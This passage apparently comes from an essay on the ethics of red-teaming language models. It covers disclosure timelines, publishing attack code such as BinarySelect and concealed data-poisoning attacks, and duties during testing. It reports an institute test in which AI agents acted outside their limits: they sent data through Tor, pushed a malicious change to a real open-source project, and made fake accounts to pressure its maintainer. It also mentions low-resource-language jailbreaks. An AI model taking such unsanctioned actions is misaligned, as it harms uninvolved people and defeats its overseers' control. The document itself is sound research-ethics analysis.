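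6. *Document the process.* The authors state whom they contacted, how and when, and when they received any reply.

The deadline gives the developer time to act, but a developer who does nothing can't suppress the finding forever. The ACL's rule covers only new adversarial techniques. If a chatbot gives a wrong dose in reply to an ordinary question, that is a fault but not a vulnerability under the policy. The researcher may publish it at once, though the hospital would still want to hear about it first.

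The 30 days may run while reviewers are reading the paper. This helps with a dilemma that Lent and colleagues take from earlier work on security ethics, in which a reviewer employed by a software company receives a confidential manuscript that reveals a serious flaw in the company's product. Warning the company would protect its customers but betray the authors' confidence. The reviewer doesn't face this choice if the authors have already told the company.

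### Why language models fit the procedure badly

The procedure depends on somebody being able to repair the flaw. Engineers can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines and sending customers an update. A language model's weakness may come from its training data or be spread across billions of parameters, and retraining may cost too much. Lent and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a large public collection of images and captions in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. Its creators took it offline, but models had already been trained on it, and their developers had to decide whether to retrain them or accept the risk. A developer can block one jailbreak with a filter, but a reworded version may still work a week later. The researcher may therefore publish an attack that still works after the 30 days are over.

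The same flaw can affect many companies' models. In the agent-hijacking competition, attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models too, so a researcher who told only Anthropic would have left the other developers and their customers unprepared. Telling every affected developer takes a lot of work, since, as Lent and colleagues point out, the field rewards researchers for testing as many models as possible and each disclosure requires personal correspondence. Telling more people also makes a leak more likely.

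Open weights are the hardest case, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies and may not know who has them. Lent and colleagues compare this with a dilemma from security ethics, in which researchers find a flaw in a medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Patients have a right to know about the danger, but they can't get a repair, and publication may help an attacker. A language model is usually easier to replace than an implant, so telling its users will more often be the better choice.

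Disclosure is still worthwhile when no repair exists. The developer can watch for the attack, and a hospital that hears of it can restrict what its chatbot can do. For language models, though, the researcher should probably ask how long people need to prepare rather than how long a repair will take.

### The dispute over publishing attack code

Researchers also disagree about whether to publish the programs that carry out their attacks. Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, published a program that attacks text classifiers with fewer queries. BinarySelect removes one half of the text, then the other, keeps whichever half matters more to the classifier, and repeats this until one word is left, whereas TextFooler deletes each word in turn. Finding the first word in a text of n words takes about 2 × log₂(n) queries instead of n, so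 a text of 256 words takes roughly 16. In attacks on a BERT model that classified Yelp reviews, this reduced the average number of queries from 222 to 150. The attacks also became slightly weaker, and the classifier's accuracy under attack was 52.6% instead of 47.2%.

Ghosh and Rusert acknowledge that someone could use the program to harass people. They argue that the benefits are greater, because other researchers can build defences against it and people without expensive computers can take part in the research. They add that the word-replacement part of their attack was already well known. These are good reasons, but an attack that needs less computing power is also easier for harassers to run, and they did not try to measure whether harassers or researchers would gain more.

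Lent and colleagues favour releasing code where appropriate. They argue that criminals will take the time to rebuild an attack from its description, while defenders are busy with other work and need something they can run at once. They also oppose a general policy of keeping flaws secret, because secrets tend to get out and meanwhile give people a false sense of security. If they are right, the 36% of papers without usable code may have put defenders at a disadvantage.

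The main argument against releasing attack code is that it helps attackers act faster. Lent and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers exploited more than half of the most widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. Working code saves attackers from having to rebuild the attack, and it may remain useful for years if nobody can repair the model. It also lets people who couldn't have written the code carry out attacks.

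Many authors try to answer this objection by publishing a defence with the attack. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, showed that an attacker who added 50 examples to a sentiment classifier's training data could make it label 49% of negative sentences about a James Bond film as positive. None of the 50 examples mentioned the film. The researchers used the ACM's code as a guide, deliberately chose harmless errors, and proposed several defences, which were only partly successful. To find 42 of the 50 planted examples with the best defence, a defender would have had to know which phrase the attacker had chosen and then inspect 1,555 training examples. How far a published defence answers the objection therefore depends on how well it works and how much effort it requires.

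Researchers also have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use for propaganda, in stages over nine months. It found little evidence of misuse before publishing the largest version. Leins and colleagues praise the effort but note that it was voluntary and that many organisations would lack the resources to do the same. Some of OpenAI's critics thought the delay was a way to create hype. Researchers can also share code on request with people who explain why they need it, or describe a method in full but leave out the prompts that work best.

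The right option depends mostly on what the code adds. BinarySelect speeds up a familiar kind of attack, so publishing it seems reasonable. If a program reliably made current chatbots explain how to produce a nerve agent, researchers should at least wait to publish it until developers have had a chance to respond. The reports from Google and Anthropic described earlier suggest that many real attackers prefer simple tricks to published programs. That weakens the case for secrecy in ordinary research, but it is weak evidence about the few attackers who could do the most damage.

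### Duties during the test

A test can also harm people before anyone publishes it. Lent and colleagues describe researchers who scanned the internet for weaknesses in Ukrainian infrastructure during the war with Russia. A careless scan could have cut off services that civilians needed. The researchers designed their scan to avoid interrupting traffic, let people opt out, and worked with a charity to inform the Ukrainian authorities before publishing. In other studies, researchers have planted made-up private data in a model's training set and tried to extract that data, so that a successful attack exposed nobody.

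When testers use agents, they no longer choose every action themselves, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 while testing agents on a cybersecurity challenge. The agents had internet access, and the institute had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour in order to see what the models could do. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The institute declared a security incident and stopped all related tests.

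The agent was running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and it had also created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The institute then reviewed its records and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs, according to figures quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had also tested five other models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, so the overall rate of 8% of runs probably understates how often Mythos 5 did this. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions can account for at most two of the ten runs. If the institute had divided the runs equally among the seven models, Mythos 5 would have acted against real targets in nearly half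 of its own.

Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute knew of no real-world harm but still treated the matter as a serious security incident. The institute was right to do so, because the maintainer had not agreed to take part in an experiment and the lack of harm may have been luck. Under the ACM's code, people should not use another's computer system without reason to believe they have permission, and public access alone doesn't amount to permission. Anyone can propose a change to a public project, but its maintainers invite only honest proposals.

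AISI points out that developers don't offer models to the public under conditions like these. The incident is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use, but testers are responsible for the conditions they create. Both organisations contributed, Anthropic by training the model and letting AISI switch off its filters, and AISI by giving the model internet access.

Other testers had made similar mistakes. Anthropic has described four incidents in tests built by one of its partners. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the open internet. To look for more cases, the company searched its transcripts automatically for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found no others as serious. A search of that size is reassuring, but checking the network connection once before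 the tests would have been much easier and might have prevented all four incidents.

Testing agents therefore requires more precautions than testing chatbots. Before running the agent, testers should check whether they can reach the outside world from the test system themselves. If the task requires websites, they can provide copies or allow connections only to a short list of addresses. Someone with the authority to stop the test should watch the traffic while it runs. The testers should also decide beforehand how to warn and help any outsider the agent harms. If the hospital lets its chatbot change appointments, for example, the attackers it hires should work on a copy of the booking system with invented patients.

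In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained an open model on several years of posts from a notoriously racist and abusive section of the forum 4chan. He called it GPT-4chan and had it post thousands of messages there without telling the other users that they were arguing with a program. He also published the model, but Hugging Face, the site that hosted it, soon blocked access. Kilcher treated the project as a prank and challenged his critics to name anyone it had harmed. Hundreds of researchers signed a statement condemning it. They accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on abusive text, such as learning to detect it, but saw none for releasing the model on a forum.

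The institute did not intend its agent to contact strangers, stopped the tests when it found out, and published what had happened. Kilcher's program did what he had built it to do. He was responsible on any of the four views of responsibility, because he wrote the program, could foresee what it would post, and deployed it himself. The views differ about the institute. Someone who blames only the deployer would blame it, while someone who asks what people could have foreseen would also ask what Anthropic knew about Mythos 5 before supplying it.

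Testers can also owe something to a whole community. Lent and colleagues report that attackers can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language for which it had little training data. Speakers of such languages need someone to test for this. But outsiders have used many of these speakers' languages as data without asking, and a paper that shows how to attack a model in Tibetan could bring trouble to Tibetan speakers. Lent and colleagues recommend working with the community and seeking its consent, though they admit that delay leaves the weakness open for longer. A hospital that serves speakers of a minority language could start by asking a local patients' group to help write the tests.

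### Legal protection for outside testers

The institute had Anthropic's cooperation, but an independent researcher may have no agreement with the company. Security researchers commonly distinguish between software on their own computers, which they test without asking, and services on someone else's, which they are expected to get permission to test. Someone who downloads a model's weights can therefore attack it fairly freely, but someone who tests a hosted chatbot may break the company's terms of use, lose their account, or face a legal threat.

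In the United States, protection for good-faith security research rests largely on Department of Justice guidelines, revised in 2022, that tell federal prosecutors not to charge such researchers. Lent and colleagues stress that the guidelines don't create a legal exemption, so the research may still be illegal. The department can change the guidelines, and companies can still sue. Laws also differ between countries, which makes it hard to advise a team whose members live in several.

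In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked developers to close part of this gap by promising not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice now make a similar promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators to whom they give access after a model's release. In return, the evaluators must not disrupt the service or misuse people's data, and must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 working days. The promise covers only evaluators whom a signatory has accepted, and the chapter concerns systemic risks, so a pharmacist who tests a chatbot at home for wrong doses would not be protected.

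The testers the hospital hires to attack the system should have written permission before they start. The hospital can't give this permission alone, because the testers' messages will also reach the supplier's servers and perhaps those of the model's developer. The permission should specify the systems, dates and methods, and whom the testers must tell if they find something dangerous. It should also allow them to report a serious flaw to the model's developer, even if the supplier would prefer to keep it secret.

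### What the authors of a test set can state

Researchers can't control who downloads a list of prompts, but they can state its limits prominently. Leins and colleagues recommend that every new dataset come with a *data statement*, which explains where the texts came from, why the authors chose them and whom they might harm. They suggest a structured risk assessment for code and models too. Cahill and colleagues consider ignoring a licence a breach of scientific integrity, and encourage authors to state the terms on which others may use what they publish.

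For an adversarial test set, a useful statement would cover

- the question the authors built it to answer, such as which of two automated attacks works better;
- conclusions that it can't support, such as that a product is safe for patients;
- what the authors counted as harm, who decided, and how to judge the answers;
- how many of the prompts are really different from one another;
- the date, and whether developers may since have trained their models on the prompts;
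- where to report errors, and where to find a newer version.

For AdvBench, the fourth item could give HarmBench's much lower count of distinct behaviours. The second item would help a buyer most, because the hospital could simply show it to the supplier.

Besides writing a statement, authors can keep some of the prompts private and offer to run them for others, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test. They can also withdraw a test set once models have learned it. The ACM's code says that organisations should monitor how far society has come to depend on their systems, and that their responsibilities are likely to change as more people adopt them. Although the code was written with larger systems in mind, the principle also fits a list of prompts that thousands of papers have cited. Its authors can now see how popular it has become, though they could not have predicted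 this.

Leins and colleagues leave open whether people who released older datasets should have to add such statements. Adding them to the most popular datasets would take an afternoon. The best place for the warning is inside the data file, since a separate page can get lost when somebody copies the data, as happened to OpenAI's advice about Whisper in Microsoft's catalogue.
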